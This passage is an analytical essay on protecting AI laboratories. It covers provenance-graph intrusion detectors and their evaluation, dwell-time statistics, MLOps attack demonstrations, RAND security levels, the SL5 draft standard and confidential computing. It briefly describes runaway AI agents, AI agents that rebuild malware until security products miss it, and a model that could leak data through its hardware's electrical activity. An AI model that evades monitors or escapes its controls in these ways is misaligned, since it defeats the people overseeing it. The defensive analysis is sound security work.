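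Travel restrictions might have made a difference at Google, since Ding spent almost five months in China while the uploads were going on. But he had already been uploading files for five months before he left.

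## Provenance graphs: detecting an intrusion by linking its steps

Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads long before anyone connected them with the rest of his conduct. Most of a patient intruder's steps, such as signing in, starting a program or moving a file, look just as ordinary in a log. Provenance graphs are meant to find the connections between such steps automatically. They show which process (running program) accessed which file or network connection, using nodes joined by arrows. A program that sends a file to an outside address is unremarkable, but it is worth investigating if the arrows lead back to an attachment that somebody opened three weeks earlier.

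### From log entries to one story

*Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that turns raw logs into an account of the attack. KAIROS starts with records that operating systems can already produce. In an example from *Orthrus* (Jiang, Bilot and colleagues, 2025), a web server answers a visitor, and the log shows the server receiving a request from an address, opening a page, reading it and sending a reply. The server, the page and the address become nodes in a graph, and each log entry becomes a timestamped arrow between nodes. KAIROS uses three kinds of node (processes, files and network connections) and nine kinds of event, such as reading a file or starting a process.

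For each node, KAIROS keeps a list of 100 numbers that summarises the node's history, and updates the list after every event. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) had pointed out that if an intrusion makes sense only in light of earlier events, a system that keeps no record of those events can't detect it.

A neural network then learns normal behaviour from a period when the operators believe nobody was attacking. It predicts what kind of event will occur between two nodes, given their histories and neighbours. Its error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the actual event. An event assigned a probability of 90% has an error of 0.1, and one assigned 1% has an error of 4.6.

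Unusual but harmless events are common, so KAIROS looks for groups of related unusual events. In each 15-minute window, it marks a node as suspicious if the node is rare and took part in an event whose error was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average. Rarity is ln(*N* / (*N*ᵥ + 1)), where *N* is the number of windows and *N*ᵥ is the number in which the node appeared. Over 1,000 windows, a file that has never appeared before scores 6.9, while one that appeared in 499 of them scores 0.7.

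KAIROS links two windows if they share a suspicious node, even when quiet hours separate them. A window's score is the average of its large errors, and the score of a linked series is the product of its windows' scores. Three linked windows that score 3 each therefore score 27 together, more than an isolated window that scores 10. If a series' score exceeds a threshold, KAIROS raises an alarm, picks out the densest groups of suspicious events and draws them as a small graph for an analyst.

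### The attacks that DARPA staged

DARPA, the US military's research agency, produced most of the data researchers use to test these detectors. In its exercises, a team of testers attacked web, email and login servers while generating harmless activity such as browsing and reading email. Other teams recorded all this activity with systems named THEIA, CADETS and ClearScope. A later exercise, OpTC, covered 500 Windows machines for seven days of normal activity and three days that included attacks.

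In one THEIA recording, the attackers exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, installed a program and gained administrator rights. A few days later they took over the mail program and used it to scan the network for other machines. Their activity made up 3,119 of the recording's 32.4 million events. KAIROS reduced the recording to a graph of about 30 events that matched DARPA's description of the attack almost completely. The graph left out Firefox's connections to the attackers' addresses, because browsers routinely contact unfamiliar addresses.

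| Recording | Events (millions) | Attack events | Attack windows found | False windows | Share of flagged windows that were correct | The same after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 3, THEIA | 32.4 | 3,119 | 9 of 9 | 2 | 82% | 91% |
| Exercise 3, CADETS | 10.1 | 1,248 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Exercise 3, ClearScope | 9.7 | 647 | 5 of 5 | 2 | 71% | 71% |
| Exercise 5, THEIA | 55.4 | 86,111 | 2 of 2 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
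| Exercise 5, CADETS | 26.5 | 793 | 7 of 7 | 9 | 44% | 100% |
| Exercise 5, ClearScope | 40.0 | 4,044 | 10 of 10 | 5 | 67% | 67% |
| OpTC | 75.0 | 33,504 | 22 of 22 | 16 | 58% | 84% |

KAIROS flagged every window that contained an attack, but it also flagged 36 of 2,376 harmless windows, or 1.5%. At 96 windows a day, that is about one and a half wrongly flagged windows a day. However, Cheng and colleagues counted only nine attacks in these recordings, and a detector that misses more than a quarter of all attacks would still have about a 5% chance of finding all nine.

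The last column needs caution because Cheng and colleagues reclassified 20 of the 36 false windows as correct after seeing the results. In one case, the attackers had used a web server to get in and then left it alone, but KAIROS kept flagging it while it served ordinary visitors. An administrator would want to know about that server. But relabeling only a detector's false alarms, and only as correct, is almost certain to improve its score.

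### What counts as a correct alarm

In *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bilot and Pasquier (2025) object to how the whole field evaluates detectors. They consider current detectors "nowhere near ready for real-world use" despite claims of near-perfect detection, and identify three generous ways of deciding which parts of a graph are malicious. Pasquier helped build KAIROS, so the criticism comes partly from within the field.

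Some researchers label every node within two steps of a real attack node as malicious. Others, including KAIROS's developers, label whole batches of events, so a flagged batch counts as correct even if nearly everything in it was harmless. A third method is to label everything that descends from a compromised process. Bilot and Pasquier went through the DARPA recordings by hand and found between 41 and 123 malicious nodes in each, whereas earlier work had labelled thousands.

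The choice of scoring method can change a detector's results. Cheng and colleagues report that a competing detector, ThreaTrace, wrongly flagged more than 63,000 nodes in one DARPA recording even under the two-step rule. When they scored KAIROS on whole recordings instead of windows, its share of correct alarms in the exercise 3 CADETS data rose from 80% to 100%, with no change to the detector. Analysts read KAIROS's small summary graphs rather than the windows, which answers part of the objection, but the published accuracy figures are for the windows.

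ORTHRUS, by Jiang and colleagues, aims to raise fewer, more precise alerts. On six DARPA recordings, it flagged at least one node involved in each attack and raised fewer false alarms than five earlier systems. Bilot and Pasquier argue that this is the right goal because an analyst needs one reliable starting point and can trace the rest of the attack from there.

Velox, a much simpler program, then did about as well. It feeds the names of two nodes (file paths, command lines and network addresses) to a small neural network, which predicts what kind of event connects them, and it ignores the graph's history. *Sometimes Simpler is Better* (2025) reports that Velox matched or beat the best existing systems on five of seven DARPA datasets. The comparison took more than 453 days of computing time, and the researchers also tuned the older systems, a step often missing from earlier comparisons.

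That result casts doubt on the idea behind this approach, because if names alone reveal the attacks, the detector isn't finding them by linking their steps. Linking may be unnecessary, but it seems more likely that the attacks were too easy to spot. Bilot and Pasquier cite research that found artificial background activity and conspicuous attacks in the DARPA data, both of which inflate the scores. An intruder who uses a stolen password and the company's own tools would leave fewer strange names.

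Even Velox's near-perfect score on one recording measures only how well it ranks suspicious nodes. To use it, a security team must also set an alarm threshold without knowing where the attacks are. Bilot and Pasquier also found that detectors can give very different results when run twice with identical settings. They have released a shared test system, described in *PIDSMaker* (2026), with eight detectors and one set of labels, which should at least make future comparisons fairer.

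### A thousand false alerts a day

Real attacks are rarer than staged ones, so false alarms can swamp the true ones, as they would for a scanner that searches a large library for poisoned models. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags one harmless event in 10,000. Every day it produces about 10 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in a hundred is genuine. In general, the genuine share is

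*d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π)),

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and π is the malicious share of all events.

Checking every alert for five minutes would take 84 hours a day, or more than ten full shifts. Catching 100% of malicious events instead of 99% would add one true alert every ten days, while cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would make half the alerts genuine. *OCR-APT* (2025), which proposes using a language model to write up the suspicious parts of a graph, also identifies false alarms as the usual weakness of detectors that look for unusual behaviour.

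The same detector would look far better on DARPA's data. In the Firefox recording, about one event in 10,000 belonged to the attack, a hundred times the share in this example, so half the alerts would be genuine.

Linking events can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the 10 million events fall into a million connected groups of ten, and all ten malicious events belong to one group. The company raises an alarm only when the detector flags at least two events in the same group. If false alerts are independent, about 0.45 harmless groups a day will trigger an alarm, so the company gets about one false alarm every two days instead of a thousand a day. The malicious group will almost certainly still trigger an alarm.

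False alarms aren't independent, however. In one DARPA recording, KAIROS repeatedly flagged a screen-capture program that hadn't appeared in its training data. New software produces groups of connected, unfamiliar events, much as an intrusion does. After Cheng and colleagues retrained KAIROS on the first day's false alarms, the number of falsely flagged windows on the second attack day fell from two to none. But if an intruder is already active and an analyst mistakes the activity for new software, retraining will train the detector to treat the intrusion as normal.

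### Twelve chances to notice

Each extra step gives defenders another chance to notice the intruder. If they have an independent 10% chance of noticing each of twelve steps, their chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Their chance of noticing one before the twelfth step, when the intruder may already be taking the weights, is about 69%.

As in the invented laboratory, though, steps may escape notice together. Suppose four in five intruders know how to avoid the company's monitoring, while the fifth has a 50% chance of being detected at each step. The average chance of detection per step is still 10%, but defenders now notice only 20% of intrusions. If all twelve steps are either detected or missed together, defenders notice 10% of intrusions, the same as if each intrusion had only one step.

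Real espionage looks more like these cases than the hopeful one. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues at Google, September 2025) describes a backdoor that gave intruders long-term access to American organisations, including law firms and software providers. The intruders installed it on network equipment that can't run ordinary monitoring software. According to Google's account, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), their methods for moving through networks and stealing data "generate minimal to no security telemetry".

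Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives an even clearer example of one technique hiding many steps. Many companies run dozens of virtual machines on one physical server. An intruder who controls the software that runs them can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to it. A provenance graph that KAIROS built from that machine's logs would contain no trace of the theft, so even a better neural network could not detect it.

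Defenders therefore gain more by adding a different kind of record than by collecting more of the same. If three sources, such as server logs, network equipment and storage systems, each have an independent 10% chance of ever exposing an intruder, together they have a 27% chance. That still isn't high, but an intruder can't eliminate it by learning only one way to hide.

### How long intruders stay

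Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, publishes the best-known figures on dwell time. The median in its 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs at the victims' companies. Intrusions with the BRICKSTORM backdoor lasted 393 days on average, but this isn't directly comparable with the medians because a few very long cases can raise an average a lot.

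These figures cover only intrusions that somebody discovered and asked Mandiant to investigate. In 44% of ransomware cases, the criminals ended their own dwell time by telling the victim about the intrusion, which they have to do to get paid. Spies have no such reason to reveal themselves, so the 14-day median is a poor guide to how long a spy could stay in an AI laboratory.

Better detection can even make the figures look worse, because a company that finally finds a three-year-old intrusion adds a three-year case to the statistics. Mandiant attributes the latest rise to the large number of espionage and North Korean cases. That explanation concerns who was caught in 2025, and the rise may not reflect a change in how long intruders generally stay.

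Kutscher (2026) warns in *M-Trends 2026* that keeping logs for the usual 90 days leaves victims of the longest campaigns unable to see how the intruder got in. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so more than half outlasted such logs. Keeping provenance data for longer takes a lot of storage. The OpTC recordings take up a few dozen terabytes. If 30 terabytes cover 500 machines for ten days, keeping the same detail for 393 days would take nearly 1,200 terabytes.

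The tests of KAIROS don't show how well it links events over such long periods. The OpTC attack lasted three days, and the intruders in the Firefox case waited only a few days between stages.

### Malware that rewrites itself after detection

The steps of an intrusion also become harder to notice if the intruder learns from each detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude models to do this automatically. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian group behind the SolarWinds operation.

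The group's AI agents tested its malware against security products. If a product detected it, the agents modified, rebuilt and retested the malware until none did, and the group then used the new version. Some of the malware was also designed to block security updates on the victim's machine, so new detection rules might never reach it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

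Anthropic concludes that a capable attacker can now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders produce them, but it gives no figure for how often a rebuilt program escaped detection on a victim's machine. Its argument mainly concerns rules that recognise a particular file. A rebuilt program still has to read the documents it steals and send them somewhere, which a detector that models behaviour could notice.

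Such a detector is also harder for attackers to test against. They can try their malware on commercial security products in private, but they can't easily obtain a model trained on one laboratory's own activity, so they would have to infer what it classifies as normal. Cheng and colleagues argue that imitating normal behaviour well enough is difficult. That seems fair for an intruder who has just broken in, but one who has spent weeks reading internal documents is better placed to do it. A detector like Velox may be the easiest to fool, since an AI agent can change file names and command lines in seconds.

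### What is different about a training cluster

The published tests of KAIROS, ORTHRUS and Velox use recorded activity from ordinary computers, servers and Android devices, so they don't measure detection or false-alarm rates on a training cluster. At least three things would make intrusions harder to detect there.

Research work is irregular. A researcher may run a new program every afternoon, with new packages and a new output folder, while a web server does much the same thing every day. KAIROS would give each unfamiliar file the maximum rareness score. Many of these files would also be connected to one another, so requiring several linked alerts would help less than it does in an office.

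Machines also routinely read terabytes of data and write large checkpoints, so a thief who copies a checkpoint to another internal server may look like a researcher making a backup. KAIROS records that a process sent something to an address but not how many bytes it sent, and it would need that number to distinguish a stolen model from a short status message.

The most important work happens on accelerators, the graphics processors and similar chips that do the calculations. The operating system records that a program opened the chip's driver, but not what the chip calculated. Fast network cards can also move data directly between accelerators on different machines without the operating system handling each transfer. A malicious runtime module like (A)iSpy, which repeats a poisoned image in memory, would leave the same file reads in the provenance graph as an uncompromised run.

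The volume of events alone could be a problem. Cheng and colleagues report that KAIROS handles about 11,000 events a second, and that a busy machine usually produces fewer than 10,000. A thousand machines each producing close to 10,000 events a second would need around 900 copies of the detector, and the copies would need some way to share information about connected events.

A graph could still have helped at ByteDance, if the former colleagues' account is right. It would have linked an intern's login session to the altered PyTorch file, and that file to the training job that later read it. This chain is short, and it is unusual because people rarely edit installed libraries by hand. To follow commands passed through shared storage, the system would also have to detect that two machines were using the same file.

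### Detection rules for machine learning platforms

Many companies train models on commercial platforms, which log who opened a dataset or downloaded a model. These logs are much closer to what a defender wants to know than a list of file reads. However, IBM's X-Force team tested such platforms with stolen credentials, and in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson report a lack of public rules for detecting this misuse.

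Hawkins (2025), in *Becoming the Trainer*, followed this with six demonstrations on MLflow, Amazon SageMaker and Azure Machine Learning. In two, he copied models from a registry. In two more, he used a code store or stolen cloud credentials to reach the machines that run training jobs. In the last two, he replaced a stored model with one that ran his code when somebody loaded it.

He also published detection rules for SageMaker and Azure, which link ordinary log entries into a sequence. In the sequence for model theft from SageMaker, an account lists the available models, looks up the details of one, checks where its files are stored and downloads them. In the sequence for a poisoned model, the account then uploads a file. Another rule covers stopping a researcher's notebook machine, giving it new start-up settings and restarting it.

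Hawkins gives no detection or false-alarm rates for these rules, and the theft rule would probably raise many false alarms. If 200 researchers each download five models a week, it could match 1,000 legitimate downloads weekly. An intruder who already knows where a model is stored can also skip the first steps and so avoid matching the full sequence. The rule for poisoned models looks more useful if only the release account may write to the registry, because any other account that overwrites an approved model is then worth investigating at once.

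Until somebody measures these methods on a working cluster, provenance graphs may be more useful to a laboratory for investigating intrusions than for detecting them. When the LiteLLM attack became public, for instance, a company could have used a graph to trace the malicious package to every job that loaded it and every password file those jobs read. The base-rate problem hardly arises, because the investigator starts from an event already known to be malicious. But the graph has to reach back far enough, and its records have to be stored where the intruder couldn't edit them.

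## RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard: designing a laboratory to withstand states

A laboratory needs to know whom it has to keep out before it can decide how much to spend on security and how much inconvenience its researchers should accept. Measures that stop a criminal gang may barely delay an intelligence service. RAND (2024) offered a common scale, with five grades of attacker (operational capacity, or OC1 to OC5) and five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attackers of the same-numbered grade. A group of engineers has since drafted a standard for SL5.

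RAND's scale covers only the theft of model weights. RAND chose weights because they combine everything that went into training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. The scale doesn't cover poisoned data or sabotage, so a laboratory with a high rating could still be sabotaged, as ByteDance was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the framework to research ideas.

### Five grades of attacker

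| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
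| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The budgets understate what a state can do. An OC4 operation has $10 million for 100 people for a year, or $100,000 each, which is about a salary. That budget excludes the cost of the operation's main advantage, which is what the state built earlier, such as access to communication networks and tools it can reuse against many targets.

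RAND estimates that the leading states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A laboratory that can resist OC4 operations would therefore face far fewer dangerous attacks, even if it had no defence against OC5 operations.

The grades assume that people, time and money increase together. OpenAI's runaway agents don't fit this pattern. They outnumbered the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation, but they worked for only days, like an OC1 hobbyist, and had no state's infrastructure behind them. If automated attacks become common, headcount will be a poor measure of an attacker's strength.

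### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors (routes an attacker could take to get closer to the weights) in nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation. The other four are unusual access to data or networks (for instance, by picking up a computer's stray radio signals), physical intrusion, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

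The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and asked how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed with each vector. They then showed the experts tentative scores, collected objections and held workshops. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers. The published scores are the researchers' judgement of where opinion centred, not calculated averages or measured success rates.

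A few rows from the table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* show how differently the chances increase. The original table uses scores from 1 to 5, each representing one of these ranges.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
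| Reaching a network with no outside connection | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Getting an agent hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

These figures are probably more reliable as a rough ranking than as literal probabilities. The assumed victim is an average technology company at SL1 (except where a vector targets a specific defence), and an attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. "Over 80%" therefore doesn't mean that a state would steal a well-defended model four times out of five. Some scores also make little sense if read literally. An OC5 attacker gets 20–40% for a military takeover, and the definition includes the attacker's willingness to go ahead, but few people would claim that a leading state that needed the weights would seize the building in one case out of four.

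The scores are also defined inconsistently. A note under the table refers to an arbitrary attacker of each grade, while the accompanying explanation refers to the most capable one. The difference matters most at OC3, which covers both employees and criminal gangs, whose abilities are very different.

The way RAND turns these scores into security levels is more troubling. If a vector has the lowest score for an attacker, RAND treats it as infeasible and doesn't require the matching security level to defend against it, even though that score allows a success rate of up to 20%. The table has nine vectors (the text says eight) that are "infeasible" for OC3 but feasible for a state. An OC3 group with an independent 5% chance on each of the nine would have a 37% chance of making progress through at least one. A real group wouldn't attempt all nine, which include a military takeover, but calling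 them "infeasible" still understates the risk.

The experts agreed more about ordinary hackers than about states, and they disagreed widely about attacks that use stray signals or large stocks of unknown flaws. RAND suspects that its estimates are too low, because national security experts said the public never learns of most major state operations. That could well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

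### What each level adds

| Level | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products | Not specified |
| SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, logs of every sensitive use, outside reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, decoys | Two |
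| SL4 | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights while in use, audited hardware, vetted investors | Four |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, very few permitted suppliers | Eight |

Each level includes everything below it. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied consistently, and it isn't designed to stop insiders. At SL3 the laboratory must assume that someone already has access they shouldn't have. Researchers can use the weights only through software that performs a few simple operations and doesn't release the file. At SL4 the laboratory builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software for them.

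As with independent builds, extra layers help only to the extent that they fail separately. If one administrator's account controls all eight layers, an attacker who steals that account can bypass them all.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It also defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at a lower level "can likely thwart" its intended attacker, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

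### A design for 2028

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its March 2026 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, mainly covers the parts that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. People from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse it.

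The draft assumes an OC5 attacker and has a wider purpose than RAND's scale. Thiergart and colleagues want to protect models, research and software from sabotage as well as theft. They also count a misaligned AI model (one pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specifically for one.

The laboratory in this scenario could earn more from its models' research than from selling access to the models, so it could afford to cut its best model off from the internet. Everything would run on a network with no outside connection. The network could cover several buildings, joined by encrypted links, and would contain the weight enclaves, with their cap on outbound data.

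Only tested and signed code could run in an enclave, and nobody could open an interactive session there. Experiments written by the models would run elsewhere on the isolated network, in sandboxes with few permissions. This would let research continue without a human reviewing every program, while keeping unreviewed code away from the weights.

These rules would have stopped several of the intruders in earlier cases. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a network with no outbound connection, and the malicious LiteLLM packages could have collected passwords but not sent them out. The SolarWinds backdoor had a valid signature, so an enclave could still have run it, but the intruders would have had no direct way to control it from outside.

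The network has to be in rooms built to the US government's rules for handling secret intelligence. People enter through two interlocking doors, and wireless devices are forbidden. Racks that process the most sensitive weights need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding guards against an eavesdropper outside and against a model that learns to send messages by varying its hardware's electrical activity. Nobody is known to have stolen a large model by either method, so a laboratory with limited money should probably improve its credential security first.

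Traffic between buildings passes through two encryption devices in series, made by different companies, so a flaw in one company's device doesn't expose it. This arrangement would help less if both devices used the same mathematical method and somebody broke it. That possibility became less remote in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. A joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread, according to a Reuters report in Daily Sabah.

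### Two people, five tiers and a long list of suppliers

Important operations on the weights or their encryption keys would need approval from two people, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. The laboratory could enforce this by splitting a key. In the simplest method, it picks a random string *A* as long as the key *K* and computes *B* = *K* ⊕ *A*, where ⊕ means that each bit of *B* is 1 if the corresponding bits of *K* and *A* differ and 0 otherwise. One person holds *A* and the other holds *B*. Either string is useless alone, but together they give *K* = *A* ⊕ *B*.

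Under a two-person rule, a thief needs a second person's approval, but that person doesn't have to be corrupt. Someone who approves twenty routine requests a day may stop reading them, and an intruder who controls both people's computers may not need the cooperation of either. Rotating the pairs makes collusion harder but doesn't prevent careless approval.

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five tiers according to their access. All staff complete a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the company interviews people in the top two tiers and their references. It rescreens staff in the lowest tier every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. Staff in the third tier have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and those in the fourth have to report travel.

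Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, would probably have broken several of these rules. He hid two outside companies from his employer, so he might also have lied on a form that asked about them. The rules would still help if Google compared his answers with other records, such as company registrations or his badge and login data.

The design also covers suppliers. The laboratory keeps an inventory of its direct suppliers, passes its security requirements on to their subcontractors, and inspects critical hardware with methods such as X-rays. It also tests a sample of its AI chips before accepting them. If an attacker alters 20 chips out of 10,000 and the laboratory tests 200 at random, there is only about a one-in-three chance that the sample includes an altered chip. The tests check whether the security features work, and an altered chip might pass them even if it were sampled.

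### Keeping weights secret from the computer that runs them

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to calculate with them. AI chips, or accelerators, sit inside a host computer that controls them and can normally read their memory. An intruder with administrator rights on the host could therefore copy the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the accelerator block access to its memory, even by the host's administrator.

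The manufacturer puts a secret identity key into each chip at the factory. When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its own firmware (the basic software that controls it) and signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds. In a step called attestation, a separate server that stores the decryption key for the weights checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved value. If the signature is valid and the hash matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that chip can read.

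The host then delivers the encrypted weights. The accelerator must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting them, because even brief access to the decrypted weights would let the host copy them. When the calculation is finished, the accelerator encrypts the output before restoring access. Large models run on many accelerators, so the accelerators must also identify one another and encrypt everything they exchange.

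An intruder like those on the Ray servers would then see only encrypted data. The intruder could still shut the model down and perhaps send it requests, so the protection is mainly against copying. It also depends on which code the chip is allowed to run. A malicious module like (A)iSpy could tamper with training even inside a perfectly isolated accelerator if someone had signed it.

Approved operations can be dangerous in combination. Much of a language model's computation is multiplying a matrix of weights *W* by a list of numbers *x*. If a compromised host could choose *x* and read the result, it could set one entry of *x* to 1 and the rest to 0, and *Wx* would be one column of *W*. Repeating this for every position would reveal the whole matrix, even though each multiplication was an ordinary, signed operation.

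Thiergart and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. The chip's firmware could accept operations only in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, engineers could merge many operations into one larger program, which would hide the intermediate results from the host, and verify that program as a whole. The second method wouldn't need the chipmaker's help, but it would make the software harder to write and change. Whether either method can handle training and research on a model's internals is an open question.

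Current chips fall short of the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend partly on a protected area in the host's main processor, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to control both. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they say their products can resist.

Two attacks published in 2025 showed why that exclusion matters. A team led by KU Leuven in Belgium built a device for about $50, called Battering RAM, that sits between a server's processor and its memory and defeats protections sold by Intel and AMD. Later that year, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University described TEE.fail, a similar attack on newer servers that used less than $1,000 of equipment. They recovered the keys that Intel processors use for attestation by watching encrypted memory traffic.

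With those keys, the team could make an unprotected machine appear genuine, including in a setup that used Nvidia's confidential computing. They didn't have to read the accelerator's own memory. If a laboratory's key server accepted the forged attestation, it would send the decryption key to a machine that the attacker could read. This is possible because the accelerator relies on the main processor.

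Both attacks require physical access to the server, so a remote attacker with only a stolen password can't use them. They are a bigger concern for a laboratory that rents computing from other companies, whose technicians can open the machines. The draft's guarded rooms would make such tampering much harder. The draft also calls for accelerators that can detect tampering and, if necessary, erase their secrets, but chipmakers have to include these features in the design years before the chips are available.

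### Where laboratories stand

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters, in a story carried by Daily Sabah, could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded. The rating is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If it is right, the companies are roughly prepared for criminal gangs and ordinary insiders, but well short of what they would need against a state.

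"Just below SL3" could also describe very different situations. A laboratory might lack one minor control, or it might have an old copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, which could let a thief bypass every other defence. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which controls were missing and whether anybody had tried to exploit the gap.

In May 2025, Anthropic said the security measures it was adopting as a precaution for Claude Opus 4 protected weights against non-state attackers, though it expected the first version to be imperfect. Its policy at the time did not cover states that targeted the company specifically or the most sophisticated insiders. The policy's aim was close to that of SL3 but narrower, because SL3 is also meant to stop senior researchers who turn against their employer.

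Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had an appendix of about two pages on weight security. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, models' growing ability to attack computer systems was the biggest cause of changes in that report, including in its weight security appendix. Yet Anthropic's policy has no formal threshold for that ability, so an increase doesn't automatically require stronger protection of the weights.

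The commentary also notes Anthropic's disclosure that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* appears to describe the same lapse. The lapse concerned misuse prevention rather than theft of weights, but a company that overlooks a missing filter for eleven months could presumably overlook a missing security control too, which is a good reason to want outside checks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an outside audit of these risk reports but has not done so.

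Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's scale more directly, recommending security in line with SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework listed controls such as layered defences and independent audits but didn't link them to RAND's levels. Both documents describe intended security, so they don't show how well either company would withstand an attack.

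### What SL5 would cost in research speed

The argument for starting now is mostly about lead times. A company that decides in 2028 that it needs SL5 can't change the chips it bought in 2027 or build a shielded data centre in six months. Thiergart and colleagues describe early preparation as keeping an option open. The laboratory spends money on buildings and chip designs now, but can decide later whether to accept the strictest working rules.

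That option would still be expensive, and the rules would slow research. If testing and signing takes a day, a researcher who needs twenty attempts to understand a model's behaviour would spend four working weeks on work that might now take an afternoon. Allowing experiments outside the enclave helps, but some research needs direct access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that only a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

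A simple calculation shows what the two sides would need to settle. Suppose strong security slows a laboratory by a fraction *s*, which costs it 12*s* months of progress a year. Without that security, thieves have a probability *p* of stealing its best model each year, and a theft would cost it a lead of *L* months. On commercial grounds alone, security is worthwhile if

*pL* > 12*s*

With a six-month lead and a 20% slowdown, the yearly chance of theft would have to exceed 40% for the security to be worthwhile. With a 5% slowdown, the threshold falls to 10%. The formula overstates the benefit of security by assuming that it stops every theft. It also ignores harm to everyone else, such as when a stolen model helps criminals or another state's military. That harm could justify much more security than a company would choose on its own, and it is the main reason to treat security as a public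 question.

Competition makes the problem worse. If only one laboratory accepts a 20% slowdown, it may lose its lead to a careless rival, whose model might then be stolen instead. Google DeepMind's framework also argued that one company's security has much less social value if others don't adopt similar measures.

Selling access to the model adds another difficulty because customers need a connection to it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 buildings that only run finished models. They would use data diodes (hardware that lets data travel in only one direction) and mathematically verified rules for communication between parts of the system. Their software would be fixed and their connections limited, which might suit a stable product but would be awkward for a company that updates its model or adds features every few weeks.

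### Whether a company can hold off a state

Some of the experts RAND consulted thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. History supports their view, since US intelligence agencies have lost some of their secret hacking tools despite clearances, guarded buildings and large budgets. If the attacker is a company's own government, officials may also be able to compel staff to cooperate instead of breaking in.

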